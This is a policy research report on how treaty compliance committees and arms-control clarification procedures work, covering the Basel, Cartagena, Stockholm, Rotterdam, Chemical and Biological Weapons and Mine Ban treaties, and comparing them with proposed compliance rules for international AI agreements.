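A short list of cases is poor evidence that countries are complying. The Basel Convention's committee had no cases in its first six sessions and then ten in less than three years, mainly because the secretariat began to use a power it already had. The Stockholm and Rotterdam Conventions had no committee for 18 and 15 years respectively, because their Parties could not agree to set one up.

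### Basel's slow start

The Basel committee first met in October 2003 and had held six sessions by the end of February 2008, according to the Basel Convention's *Reports*. Nobody had brought it a case about a particular country. The Basel Convention records the reasons that the committee suggested to the governing body:

- The committee could not open a case itself.
- Campaign groups and other members of the public could not start one either.
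- The secretariat could raise only one kind of problem, a failure to meet the annual reporting duty.
- There was no money for countries that turned out to need help.
- Governments did not understand that the procedure was meant to help them.

Four of these five reasons were also arguments for more power or money, so the committee had an interest in giving them. Later events only partly support its explanation. In 2008 the governing body told the committee to deal with the lack of cases, and by March 2011 it had received its first ten, nearly all from the secretariat, although the Parties had not yet widened any trigger. The secretariat could already have referred countries for failing to submit reports, and it probably started because the Parties had made clear that they wanted cases.

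Since 2011, the Parties have also let the secretariat open a case when a country has not named a contact point or a *competent authority*, the office that handles requests to ship waste. The committee had asked for the power to open cases itself, but apparently never got it.

The caseload has grown since then. The Basel Convention's *Current submissions* lists 20 cases from the secretariat, nine from 2019 and 11 from November 2024, plus self-referrals by Togo and the Central African Republic. Its introduction mentions only 11 from the secretariat, so the committee may already have settled the older nine. The reference numbers run up to 14 for 2019 and 20 for 2024, which suggests the secretariat filed at least 34 cases in those two years. Many of these countries probably sent the missing papers soon after.

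The committee considered a record number of cases in June 2026, according to *Historic First Joint Session Brings Together Compliance Committees* (2026), a press release from the secretariat of the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm (BRS) Conventions. The committee dealt directly with eleven Parties about missing reports and national laws, and plans to finish these cases in February 2027.

### What a secretariat can see from its desk

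All 13 cases that the secretariat had filed by late 2018 concerned missing annual reports or contact details. The Parties had also let it file cases about several other duties, such as a country's duty to tell it about a national ban on waste imports, but it never did. In 2019 the Parties agreed not to extend this power.

The Basel Convention explains that these duties arise only when something happens inside a country. Suppose Sandria must notify the secretariat if it bans imports of hazardous waste. If the secretariat hears nothing, Sandria may have failed to report a ban, or it may not have one. An annual report is due whatever happens, so the secretariat knows a missing one is a breach.

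An AI agreement would have the same problem if governments had to report only when a company trained a model above a certain size. If they had to report every year, even if only to declare that there was no such model, a failure to report would be a visible breach, though this duty would not expose a false declaration.

### Cartagena: letters first, cases later

The Cartagena Protocol covers the movement between countries of *living modified organisms*, such as genetically modified seeds. Each Party must adopt biosafety measures, publish them in the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online database, name the responsible offices and send regular national reports.

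Under the 2004 rules, a Party can refer itself to the committee or complain about another Party whose conduct affects it. Since 2010 the committee has also been able to follow up problems that the secretariat finds. According to the Cartagena Protocol Compliance Committee (2021), the secretariat checks the reports and the database, then contacts the country informally unless the problem is trivial. If the country does not reply, the secretariat passes the matter to the committee.

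This process settles many problems before they become cases. The *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026), from the committee's June meeting, notes that every Party able to name a contact for the database had done so. Of the roughly 173 Parties, 119 had sent their fifth national reports by the 28 February deadline, and 135 had by the meeting. However, 25 Parties had still not supplied a contact for accidental releases that might cross a border. Brazil and Romania were among them, so the gap is not confined to small or poor countries.

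The formal cases have become more serious. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Decisions adopted by the Conference of the Parties* (2024) include cautions to Belize, Libya and Papua New Guinea, which had sent neither their third nor their fourth reports despite many reminders and offers of help. By June 2026 Belize and Libya had published their fourth and fifth reports, while Papua New Guinea told the secretariat it was having difficulties. The committee has also asked its chair to write to Afghanistan, North Korea, Dominica, Fiji and Niue, which have missed both of the latest reports, and will consider them as individual cases at its next meeting.

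The cautions may have helped, but Belize and Libya also used money the Global Environment Facility had offered for preparing reports, so their cases cannot show whether the caution or the money mattered more.

The committee has had less success with countries that lack biosafety laws. A ministry can write an overdue report with a consultant's help, but passing a law takes parliamentary time and political support. In 2024, eleven Parties had compliance action plans, and the Parties asked for donations to support them. Two years later the committee acknowledged only limited progress on legislation, despite its efforts and some financial support.

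### Air pollution: cases about actual emissions

Several protocols to UNECE's 1979 air-pollution convention limit national emissions of particular pollutants. A Party can refer itself or another Party to the convention's compliance committee, and the secretariat can also refer cases. The committee has examined countries including Norway, Greece and Spain for missing their emission limits. These cases are much more substantive than the Basel committee's, which mostly concern paperwork.

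The committee can do this partly because the protocols set numerical limits and countries report their emissions every year, so it can compare the two without interpreting a vague duty. The countries it has questioned include rich ones with capable administrations.

Even so, the committee depends on governments to send the figures. UNECE (2005) reported that Iceland, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg and Romania had not answered a questionnaire about their duties under one of the protocols, so the committee could not judge whether they were complying. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Luxembourg are rich but have small administrations.

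### Which explanations for a low caseload hold up?

Basel's list of cases is short even though many Parties have failed to meet their reporting duties. In 2012 its committee noted that no Party had met the annual reporting duty for both 2009 and 2010, according to IISD (2012), a research institute that follows environmental negotiations. In June 2018, 75 Parties had still not sent their 2014 reports, and 81 had not sent their 2015 reports. Only 8 per cent of the 2014 reports and 6 per cent of the 2015 reports had arrived complete and on time. The secretariat therefore had far more possible cases than the 13 it had filed.

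Missing reports should make cases easy to open, but they also hide more serious breaches. The Basel secretariat's cases are about paperwork and, more recently, legislation, not illegal shipments of waste. Parties are supposed to list illegal shipments in their annual reports, but many leave that part blank. The committee's tasks for 2026 and 2027 include finding out why they do so.

Triggers matter, but the Basel record shows that someone must also be willing to use them. The Parties have never let the committee open cases itself, so it depends on a secretariat whose budget they control. Naming 81 governments at once would also have overwhelmed a committee that used to meet for two days at a time, so the secretariat has filed its cases in batches.

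The promise of money has led few countries to refer themselves to Basel's committee. Oman, Togo and the Central African Republic have done so and received help from the convention's assistance fund. The committee had already approved an action plan for Togo by 2012, with money from the fund, and that experience evidently did not deter Togo from referring itself in 2016. But dozens of other countries that could have used help with their reports did not refer themselves, perhaps because the fund was small.

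No Party has ever brought a case against another under the Basel Convention. Lack of evidence explains this less well than it does for most environmental treaties, because a customs officer who opens a container of illegal waste can see the proof. Reluctance to accuse another government must be part of the reason. The convention also gives the importing country a more direct remedy. The exporting country generally has to take illegal waste back if its exporter was at fault, so a government that wants the waste removed gains little from a committee's advice.

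The remaining explanation is that committees prefer general reviews to individual cases. The Basel Convention's *Work programme (2026–2027)* gives priority to individual cases but covers them in only two paragraphs. General reviews of reporting, illegal trade, legislation and other subjects take up seven sections. In 2026 the committee arranged to finish its general recommendations in October and its individual cases the following February. This order is weak evidence of a preference, because it may reflect the governing body's timetable and the time countries need to reply. The Parties also write the programme, so the emphasis on general reviews is partly their choice.

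General reviews are useful when many countries have the same problem, because a better reporting form or a model law can help all of them without singling anyone out. But a country can ignore general advice more easily than a letter about its own breach. By October 2018 the committee had resolved 11 of the secretariat's 13 cases, yet the overall rate of reporting had not improved since 2009. Guinea-Bissau, which was the subject of one of those cases and received money from the fund, was one of only seven Parties that sent complete reports on time for both 2014 and 2015. One country is not proof, but the record suggests that individual cases worked but were too few to change what other countries did.

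### Eighteen years without a Stockholm committee

The Stockholm Convention of 2001, which has 186 Parties, bans or restricts *persistent organic pollutants*, toxic chemicals such as DDT that stay in the environment for years and build up in living things. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, which has 168 Parties, covers trade in certain dangerous chemicals and pesticides. It lets governments decide in advance whether to accept these substances as imports, but it doesn't ban them.

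Both treaties left compliance procedures for their governing bodies to work out later. The Stockholm Parties were supposed to adopt theirs at their first meeting, in 2005 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2023). They normally decided such matters by consensus, so any government could block a committee for as long as it kept objecting.

In 2015, after ten years of talks, the entire text was in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed words (Stockholm Convention, 2015). Even the word "monitor" was disputed. It had no brackets of its own in the committee's objective in 2013, was given them in 2015, and is missing from the version the Parties finally adopted.

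The drafts don't show which governments wanted which words, and one footnote mentions only an unnamed "delegation". The demands suggest that some governments wanted a committee with some independence, while others, probably mostly developing countries, feared it would criticize them for failures they could not afford to fix. The table compares the main options from 2015 with the adopted text, which is in the Stockholm Convention's *Mandate*.

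| Dispute | Options in the 2015 draft | Text adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start a case, besides a Party | The secretariat; the committee, using information from Parties; or neither | The committee must examine national reports and plans and identify questions about compliance |
| Voting | Consensus only, or three-quarters of those voting and at least nine members | Consensus if possible, otherwise four-fifths of the members |
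| Strongest measures | A statement of concern, publishing the case, or suspending rights as a last resort | A statement of concern |
| Money | A fund of US$1 billion from developed countries | Advice on support and help in obtaining it |
| Aid promised by richer Parties | Proposals to review it, and to stop any case until the committee had certified that the country received it | The committee can review it, but need not certify it before going on |
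| Developing countries that lack money or technology | Exemption from the stronger measures | No exemption, but the committee must consider a country's capacity and the help it has had |

In what looks like a trade, supporters of a stronger committee lost suspension and the power to publicize a breach, but they got a committee that must read every report and can raise questions without waiting for an accusation. An earlier option would have required it to examine the reports "in a non-intrusive manner", but the final text omits those words.

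Developing countries lost the billion-dollar fund but gained a committee that can ask whether richer countries have provided the money and technical help the treaty requires. The Montreal Protocol's committee, by contrast, avoided the question of unpaid contributions in its early years.

The certification proposal would probably have kept the committee from acting. Suppose Sandria had failed to report its stocks of a banned pesticide. Before asking about the pesticide, the committee would have had to certify that Sandria had received all the support it was due. Since the treaty does not say exactly how much support is due, Sandria could have argued about it for years.

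### How hard is it to outvote a member?

The four-fifths rule looks only a little stricter than the three-quarters option, and for a full committee of 15 it makes no difference, because both require 12 votes. The difference appears when seats are empty. The draft counted the members who voted, while the adopted text refers to four-fifths "of the members". If that means all 15 seats, the numbers are:

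| Members voting | Votes needed under the draft | Votes needed under the adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 | 9 | 12 |
| 11 (the quorum) | 9 | 12, so no vote can succeed |

The committee started with only 12 members because the Eastern European region failed to agree on candidates for its three seats, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2025 Conferences of the Parties to the Basel, Rotterdam, and Stockholm Conventions* (2025). If the rule counts all 15 seats, a single member could block any decision until the empty seats are filled. If it counts only members in office, ten of the 12 would be enough. The text doesn't settle which reading is right.

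The procedure is also slow when one Party complains about another. The accused government has 90 days to answer, the chair can give it 90 more, and it then has another 90 to comment on the committee's draft conclusions. Other Parties can attend the discussion of an individual case, but the public can't unless the country concerned agrees.

### Rotterdam's vote in 2019

After 15 years of discussion, the Rotterdam Parties ended their deadlock by taking the "unprecedented step" of voting to add the compliance procedure to the treaty in an annex (IISD, 2019).

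Using a new annex let the majority create a committee without forcing its opponents to accept it. The convention lets the Parties adopt one by a three-quarters majority if they have exhausted all efforts to reach consensus. A government that cannot accept the annex has a year to opt out in writing, after which the annex binds every Party that has not done so. However, the opponents may include the countries whose compliance most worries the others.

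The Stockholm Convention's governing body adopted its compliance procedure four years later by an ordinary decision, after another attempt had failed in 2022. The procedure covers every Party, but by its own terms it is non-binding. The Rotterdam vote may have made agreement easier, since the Stockholm Convention has a similar rule on annexes and opponents there could see that the majority might use it. Removing suspension from the text probably helped at least as much.

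Voting does not reliably end a deadlock. In 2023 some Rotterdam Parties proposed another annex, for chemicals that a few governments had kept off the treaty's list. The proposal narrowly missed the three-quarters majority it needed.

An AI agreement could face similar delays if governments hurry to sign it and leave the committee's design for later. Once the treaty is in force, governments that dislike the idea of a committee have little reason to compromise. Putting the procedure in the original treaty avoids that problem, but some governments may then refuse to join. If the drafters do leave the procedure for later, they could at least specify the majority needed to adopt it.

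### The new committees start work

The Stockholm committee first met in November 2025, in three half-day sessions online. Its chair, Jimena Nieto Carrasco of Colombia, had previously chaired the Basel committee. She said the Stockholm committee had to "catch up with more than twenty years of developments", according to the BRS Conventions' *The Compliance Committee of the Stockholm Convention launches its next phase* (2025).

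The committee met again in Geneva from 16 to 19 June 2026 and reviewed how well the Parties were carrying out their main duties, including those on aid. It also raised questions about individual countries for the first time, all of which had failed to name their official contacts. There were 21 such countries according to the Stockholm Convention (2026), but 23 according to the joint secretariat's press release.

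These breaches are very modest, but whereas the Basel committee had no cases after six meetings, this committee found them at only its second. Its duty to examine reports and plans probably helped, as did an experienced chair and secretariat. It also had a backlog to draw on, since the treaty had been in force for 22 years. It will face a harder test when a report shows that a country is still making or using a banned chemical. The committee was due to meet online in October 2026 to finish its recommendations for the governing body, which meets in Panama City in April 2027.

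The Rotterdam committee held its fourth meeting in Geneva that same June. It agreed to follow up with countries that had not named their national authorities or had never said whether they would accept imports of the listed chemicals. The answers about imports matter because countries use them under the treaty to refuse pesticides they cannot handle safely.

On 19 June the Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm committees held their first joint session. They compared experiences and found that they shared problems with data collection and national legislation. Rolph Payet, who heads the joint secretariat, linked the session to the UN's drive for efficiency. Sharing information makes sense because the same small ministry often handles all three treaties, so one visit or training course could deal with several overdue duties. Each committee must still decide its own cases, under different rules and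 for a different set of Parties.

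## How do multilateral arms control treaties clarify suspected breaches?

Arms control treaties usually let a Party formally question another Party it suspects of a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further than most by setting a ten-day deadline for the answer and letting a Party that still has doubts demand an inspection at twelve hours' notice. Apparently no Party has ever demanded one. In the best-known disputes, the accused government denied the allegation, often with counter-accusations, and the other Parties had no agreed way to find out who was right.

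### From a question to an inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the Chemical Weapons Convention for its 193 Parties. It has a secretariat with its own inspectors and an Executive Council of 41 Parties that handles suspected breaches between meetings of the governing body.

Suppose a neighbour suspects that a pesticide plant in Sandria is filling shells with nerve agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* gives the neighbour several options:

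1. It can send Sandria a *clarification request*, a formal question about a doubtful activity. Sandria has ten days to supply enough information to answer the doubt and to explain how that information resolves it.
2. It can ask the Council to share what it knows, or to obtain an answer from Sandria. In the second case the Council passes on the question within 24 hours, and Sandria again has ten days.
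3. If the answer seems inadequate, the neighbour can ask the Council to go back for more. The Council may have experts examine the available information and report the facts, but these experts have no right to enter the plant.
4. If the neighbour is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council. After 60 days without a solution, or sooner if the matter is urgent, it can request one of the governing body. Either body may recommend measures.

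Sandria can also ask the Council to clear up a suspicion about its own conduct. This resembles self-referral, except that Sandria would be trying to clear its name rather than asking for help.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification, while the Montreal Protocol gives a Party three months. But Article IX does not assign an independent body to decide whether the answer is good enough. The state that asked decides for itself, and if the dispute reaches a special session, other governments judge the answer.

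### Challenge inspection and managed access

The neighbour does not have to go through all these steps. Parties should try to settle doubts by asking questions whenever possible, but they can request a *challenge inspection* at any time. This is an inspection of any place in another Party's territory, or under its control, to resolve a question about a possible breach.

The neighbour has to name the site and supply the information behind its suspicion. Sandria then gets at least twelve hours' warning before the inspectors land, and it has no right to refuse them. The Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members (31 of 41) decide, within twelve hours of receiving the request, that it is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither Sandria nor the neighbour may take part in that decision.

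Few governments would accept such a rule if inspectors could look at everything, so *managed access* limits what they see. Sandria may protect sensitive installations and confidential information unrelated to the convention. Under the convention's Verification Annex, staff can remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, or restrict sample analysis to whether particular chemicals are present. They can also let inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If Sandria offers less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to agree with the inspectors on another way to establish the facts.

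The suspected plant might share a building with a workshop for missile guidance systems. Sandria's engineers would cover the workbenches and lock away the drawings. The inspectors would wipe the floor drains and test the samples only for nerve agents and their breakdown products. They could then get an answer about chemical weapons without learning how the missiles are guided.

Managed access works because the evidence of a breach is separate from the military secret. Sandria could not use it to hide the shells, because the shells are relevant to the convention. At least one draft AI treaty borrows from the chemical weapons rules.

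The procedure is weaker on timing. Under the annex, Sandria can delay entry to the site for up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country, although the inspectors may watch the exits in the meantime. That is long enough to move some things, but removing every chemical trace from a production line is harder.

### Why has nobody requested one?

According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no Party had requested a challenge inspection or the treaty's formal investigation of alleged use since the treaty entered into force. Reports through November 2026 on the current dispute over Sudan do not mention a request for either.

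The OPCW keeps training staff to investigate suspected breaches. Eleven inspectors and other staff took an introductory course in March 2025, and others practised with live toxic agents that May. Many governments are less prepared. By the end of May 2025, 51 Parties had not said where an inspection team should enter the country, and 107 had not provided details of the radio frequencies it could use.

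The OPCW points out that the drafters had a different security and political environment in mind, and that Parties now ask for special missions instead. It has sent such missions to Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. This partly explains the pattern, because a government whose people have been poisoned can invite the inspectors.

It doesn't explain why nobody has used the procedure against an unwilling government, where the political risks probably matter more. A government must reveal some of its evidence to make the request, which could expose a spy or a satellite's capabilities. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can use the result to claim innocence, and the Council must consider whether the accuser abused its right. The accused may also request an inspection in return. Each year without a request makes the first one look more drastic. *Requesting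 a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory", two years after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma had killed about 43 people.

The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some governments from cheating. Nobody can measure that effect, and a threat that no one has carried out in almost thirty years must be losing some of its force.

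### The questions about Alexei Navalny

The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Tomsk in August 2020. Doctors treated him in Omsk and then in Berlin. The OPCW took samples from him at Germany's request, and its designated laboratories found a nerve agent of the Novichok type.

Russia also asked the OPCW for technical assistance on 1 October 2020. Russia (2022) said it had wanted to analyse the samples from Omsk together with the OPCW's experts and compare the results. The experts' visit never took place, and Russia blamed the secretariat.

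A year later, on 5 October 2021, 45 countries, including the United States, submitted formal questions to Russia in The Hague, according to an editorial by the American state broadcaster VOA. The four questions relied on the ten-day rule in Article IX. Quinn (2021), in *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*, reports that the countries wanted to know what steps Russia had taken.

Russia replied in two days with a 235-page document. Meier and Kelle (2021) describe it as a combination of correspondence with the OPCW, previously confidential exchanges with European authorities, news articles and questions that a far-right German party had asked in parliament. Russia also used the same paragraph of Article IX to put its own questions to France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom.

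Those four governments answered on 18 October. In November, Russia (2021) accepted that they had met the deadline but called their answers "bereft of substance". On 29 November, the British delegation made a similar complaint, saying that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions" (United Kingdom, *Agenda 9d*, 2021). By then, 55 countries supported a joint statement on the poisoning, ten more than had asked Russia those questions.

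Both sides replied in time, each rejected the other's reply, and the exchange ended there. Russia's rejection was less credible, because laboratories had confirmed the poison and the poisoning had happened in Russia, but Article IX did not assign anyone to compare the answers. A challenge inspection would have been legally possible, though it is hard to say which site inspectors should have visited more than a year after the poisoning.

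### Going through the Council: Ukraine and Sudan

Parties have since used the Council as well. In July 2024, the United Kingdom (2024) and twelve other countries repeated a request that the Council help clarify reports that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Britain cited an American finding that Russian troops had used chloropicrin, a choking agent. The UK government's *OPCW 107th Executive Council UK national statement* shows that Britain had to repeat the request again that October.

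Most of the progress came instead from Ukraine's request for help from the OPCW. Ukraine controlled some of the places where its soldiers said they had been gassed. By the Council's 110th session, the secretariat had produced three reports, which "confirmed multiple violations across the Ukrainian frontline", according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The reports did not identify the perpetrators, and Ukraine was asking the OPCW to do so.

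Inspectors investigating suspected chemical weapons use in Sudan would need the cooperation of the accused government. The United States announced in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons during the civil war in 2024. In March 2026 it asked Sudan to declare any chemical munitions and production sites and to work with the OPCW, according to its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026).

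Sudan denies the allegation and set up a national committee to investigate. Flatoff (2026), in *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*, reports that the committee's interim findings reached the Council in July 2026, and that it had found no evidence in the places it examined. The American ambassador answered that a domestic inquiry was no substitute for independent verification. Sudan's foreign ministry replied that it had invited American experts to investigate on site and had received no reply.

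Outside evidence has grown since then but remains inconclusive. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) describes a report by former OPCW officials who interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses. They found the accounts credible and consistent but could not establish which substance had made people ill. They suggested that the clinic at the Al-Jaili oil refinery might still have medical records of about 20 workers who developed breathing problems in September 2024. *The Washington Post* separately reported on documents that pointed to a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions.

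In October 2026 Belgium told Sudan that its replies did not match the gravity of the published information, according to Sky News Arabia's *5 دول تصعّد ضد بورتسودان داخل منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية* (2026). The next month the OPCW's director-general said that some Parties had asked for clarification under Article IX and that the organisation had offered Sudan technical help, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Sudan failed to keep its seat on the Council, which is examining its conduct, for the term that starts in May 2027, but it remains a member until then.

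### Cuba's allegation about crop pests

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. Under Article V, the Parties commit to consulting one another about problems. In 1991 they agreed that any Party could call a *formal consultative meeting* open to all Parties, and they have held two.

Cuba called the first formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading *Thrips palmi*, a tiny insect that damages potatoes and other crops. Cuba's evidence was mainly a coincidence in time and place. In October 1996 the crew of a Cuban airliner had seen an American government plane release a mist over Matanzas province, and the insect turned up in potato fields there that December. The United States answered that its pilot had used a smoke generator to make the plane visible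 to the airliner.

The Parties met in Geneva that August and could not agree on what had happened. In a December report, their chair attributed this partly to the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time. Both were real obstacles, because an insect can also arrive in a shipment of plants or on the wind, and by the time of the meeting, ten months after the flight, nobody could have sampled whatever had come out of the plane.

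According to Think Global Health, the Parties published very few details of the consultation and left out the statements, evidence and rebuttals. So outsiders could not judge the case for themselves, and later meetings had little to learn from.

### Russia's allegation about laboratories in Ukraine

The second meeting was more public but no more conclusive. Russia requested it on 29 June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine, alleging that the United States was financing military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russia had already brought these claims to the UN Security Council three times that year (Quinn 2022, *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*).

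The meeting opened on 26 August and continued from 5 to 9 September. Quinn (2022), in *U.S., Ukraine Refute Russian Bioweapons Charges*, counted eight closed sessions and 89 Parties.

Russia relied partly on documents that it said came from captured laboratories. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) began with a 2005 agreement between the US Department of Defense and Ukraine's health ministry, which was the legal basis for American funding. Russia also submitted material on Ukraine's public health, arguing that the Parties needed it to judge what the laboratories were for.

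The agreement was public and funded work such as making laboratories safer and detecting outbreaks, though military funding can look suspicious. The United States and Ukraine explained the programme in a series of joint presentations. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, calls the allegations an escalation of a disinformation campaign that Russia had run at a low level for a decade.

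The final report of the Biological Weapons Convention (2022) records that the three governments had tried to clarify their positions and that "no consensus was reached" on the outcome. Consensus required Russia's agreement, so Russia could block any conclusion that cleared the accused. In *Right of Reply*, the American delegate Ward (2022) said that Russia had circulated a draft statement on the first day, showing that it had already made up its mind.

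The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* counted eight governments that gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many that rejected its allegations. None of the eight formally accused the United States or Ukraine. Up to about 40 of the 89 Parties present neither supported Russia nor rejected its allegations, and some of them may have wanted to stay out of a dispute between large powers.

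In October Russia then invoked Article VI, which lets a Party complain to the Security Council. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls Russia's request for an investigation unprecedented. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. An investigation by a team both sides trusted might have exposed a false allegation more convincingly than the presentations did, but the Council's members did not think Russia's evidence justified one.

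### The mine ban treaty's cooperative committee

The closest arms control counterpart to a facilitative committee belongs to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention of 1997. Article 8 commits the Parties to work together "in a spirit of cooperation" to help one another comply. The article also contains a tougher procedure, with written questions, a 28-day deadline and fact-finding missions that a majority of the Parties can authorize, but the Parties have usually preferred to talk.

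In 2014, the Parties to the Mine Ban Treaty created a Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of the president of the treaty's governing body and four other Parties. When someone reports that a Party has used banned mines, the committee considers whether the concern is credible, discusses it with the government and may suggest next steps. It can't impose a penalty. Nobody has to file a formal complaint, so a report by journalists or campaigners can be enough for the committee to begin discussions with the government.

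Ukraine's case shows that war can limit how far a suspected breach is clarified. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian rockets had scattered small anti-personnel mines in and around the city of Izium while Russian troops occupied it in 2022, and that it had verified 11 civilian casualties. Russia, which is not a party to the Mine Ban Treaty, had used such mines much more widely. Ukraine said it would study the report, but its defence ministry would not discuss the weapons it had used until the war ended. The treaty's compliance committee took up the matter with Ukraine, but it is unclear what any Ukrainian investigation found.

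In July 2025, Ukraine notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a Party at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the conflict ends. The committee had kept a dialogue going for two years, but it could offer Ukraine nothing as important as the means to hold off an invasion. The Montreal Protocol's committee had an easier task with Russia because Russia's survival did not depend on CFCs.

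### What a clarification request can do after a denial

Even an evasive reply commits a government to an account that others can test later. Sudan's committee has reported finding no evidence at the locations it examined. If the refinery clinic's records are found and describe chlorine injuries, Sudan will have to explain why its investigators missed them. Without a formal reply, it could change its story more easily.

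The request also helps governments find allies. The group of countries behind the Navalny questions grew within two months, and Russia learned in 2022 how few countries would repeat its allegations. Having allies can make it easier to agree on sanctions, although governments can impose them without using the treaty.

But a government can also use the same procedure to make accusations in bad faith. Open Nuclear Network's *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2024) warns that formal clarification creates "a very public stage" that Parties could misuse, and argues that it is easier to build confidence behind the scenes. This is good advice for honest misunderstandings, but a government with something to hide can deny it just as well in private.

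The more successful cases were those in which the accused government did not control the evidence. Ukraine could give the OPCW's experts samples from its own side of the front, and Germany had the patient in a Berlin hospital, so neither needed the accused government's permission. The experts could establish that someone had used a chemical, though identifying the culprit was harder. In the Sudan case, the crucial sites and records are inside the accused country, so its government can decide how much anyone sees unless a Party demands a challenge inspection.

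## What compliance procedures have been proposed for AI agreements?

None of the four recent proposals compared here would create a facilitative committee for AI. The most detailed one takes its procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention and halves the time a government has to answer an accusation. The others rely on company audits, public reviews or the fear of a bad reputation. They include little detail on what should happen when a government fails to comply, and less on what should happen if it wants to comply but can't.

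### What exists at the end of 2026

The first binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the convention. It enters into force only after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it. It is unclear whether they had done so by December 2026.

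The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence has a light compliance procedure. Each Party must report to the governing body within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it is carrying out the treaty. The governing body can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help Parties settle disputes amicably, but the convention does not create a committee to examine individual cases. It also avoids the most difficult subjects by leaving out national defence and letting Parties exempt activities that protect national security.

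Two other initiatives are political. Axios reported in September 2026 that the United States had announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. An incident channel gives governments a way to contact each other, but a government that doesn't respond has not necessarily broken a treaty. On 30 November, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office, Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Britain will seek support for it during its G20 presidency in 2027.

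### A treaty draft with a five-day deadline

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group. The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An Executive Council governs the agreement. The United States and China are its first members and can admit others. A separate technical body coordinates inspections and monitoring.

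Article XI sets out the compliance procedure. Suppose Sandria has joined, and a neighbour notices an undeclared building there that uses as much electricity as a large data centre. The neighbour notifies Sandria, the Council and the head of the technical body. From the time of that notice, Sandria has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain the building.

If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the neighbour can ask the Council to help clarify and judge it. The Council can share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents and hold closed technical sessions. If it concludes that Sandria has broken the agreement, it can:

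- require more monitoring, or restrict Sandria's AI activities;
- require Sandria to give up AI hardware;
- call for sanctions;
- recommend *Protective Actions*, which can include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware.

The table compares the draft with its model.

| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | 2025 draft AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a first question | 10 days | 5 days |
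| Approval of a challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Council object | Needs consensus in the Council |
| Access to the site | Up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country | Within 24 hours of the Council's decision |
| Inspectors | The OPCW's own | A team that both the accuser and the accused approve |
| Yearly limit | None | 20 in each Party's territory |

Scher and colleagues chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. They hope the procedure is fast enough that governments will wait for a ruling before resorting to force, but Article XI sets no deadline for the ruling itself. Governments also don't have to wait for one, because Article XII lets a Party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The Party should try sanctions and similar measures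 first, except in an emergency. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can treat an unjustified attack as a breach.

The inspection rule differs most from the chemical weapons model, because it lets a single Council member block an inspection. Article X contains no exception for a member under suspicion. Unless other rules exclude that member from the decision, the United States and China, the two countries whose compliance matters most, could each block an inspection of their own data centres.

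The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China, the two largest AI powers, run their own verification programmes. The technical body must give both countries all its information unfiltered. Other Parties have no such right, so Sandria would reveal more to the two countries than it could learn about them. The Council's reports are supposed to leave out as many secrets as possible, but the United States and China would already have seen the details.

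Whistleblowers could also expose a breach. An engineer who knows about a hidden data centre could report it anonymously and seek asylum abroad, and a government that retaliated would itself be in breach. The Council can propose an inspection once the technical body has analysed such information, so a case need not start with another government's accusation. The Aarhus Convention also protects complainants, but it lets them bring the case themselves.

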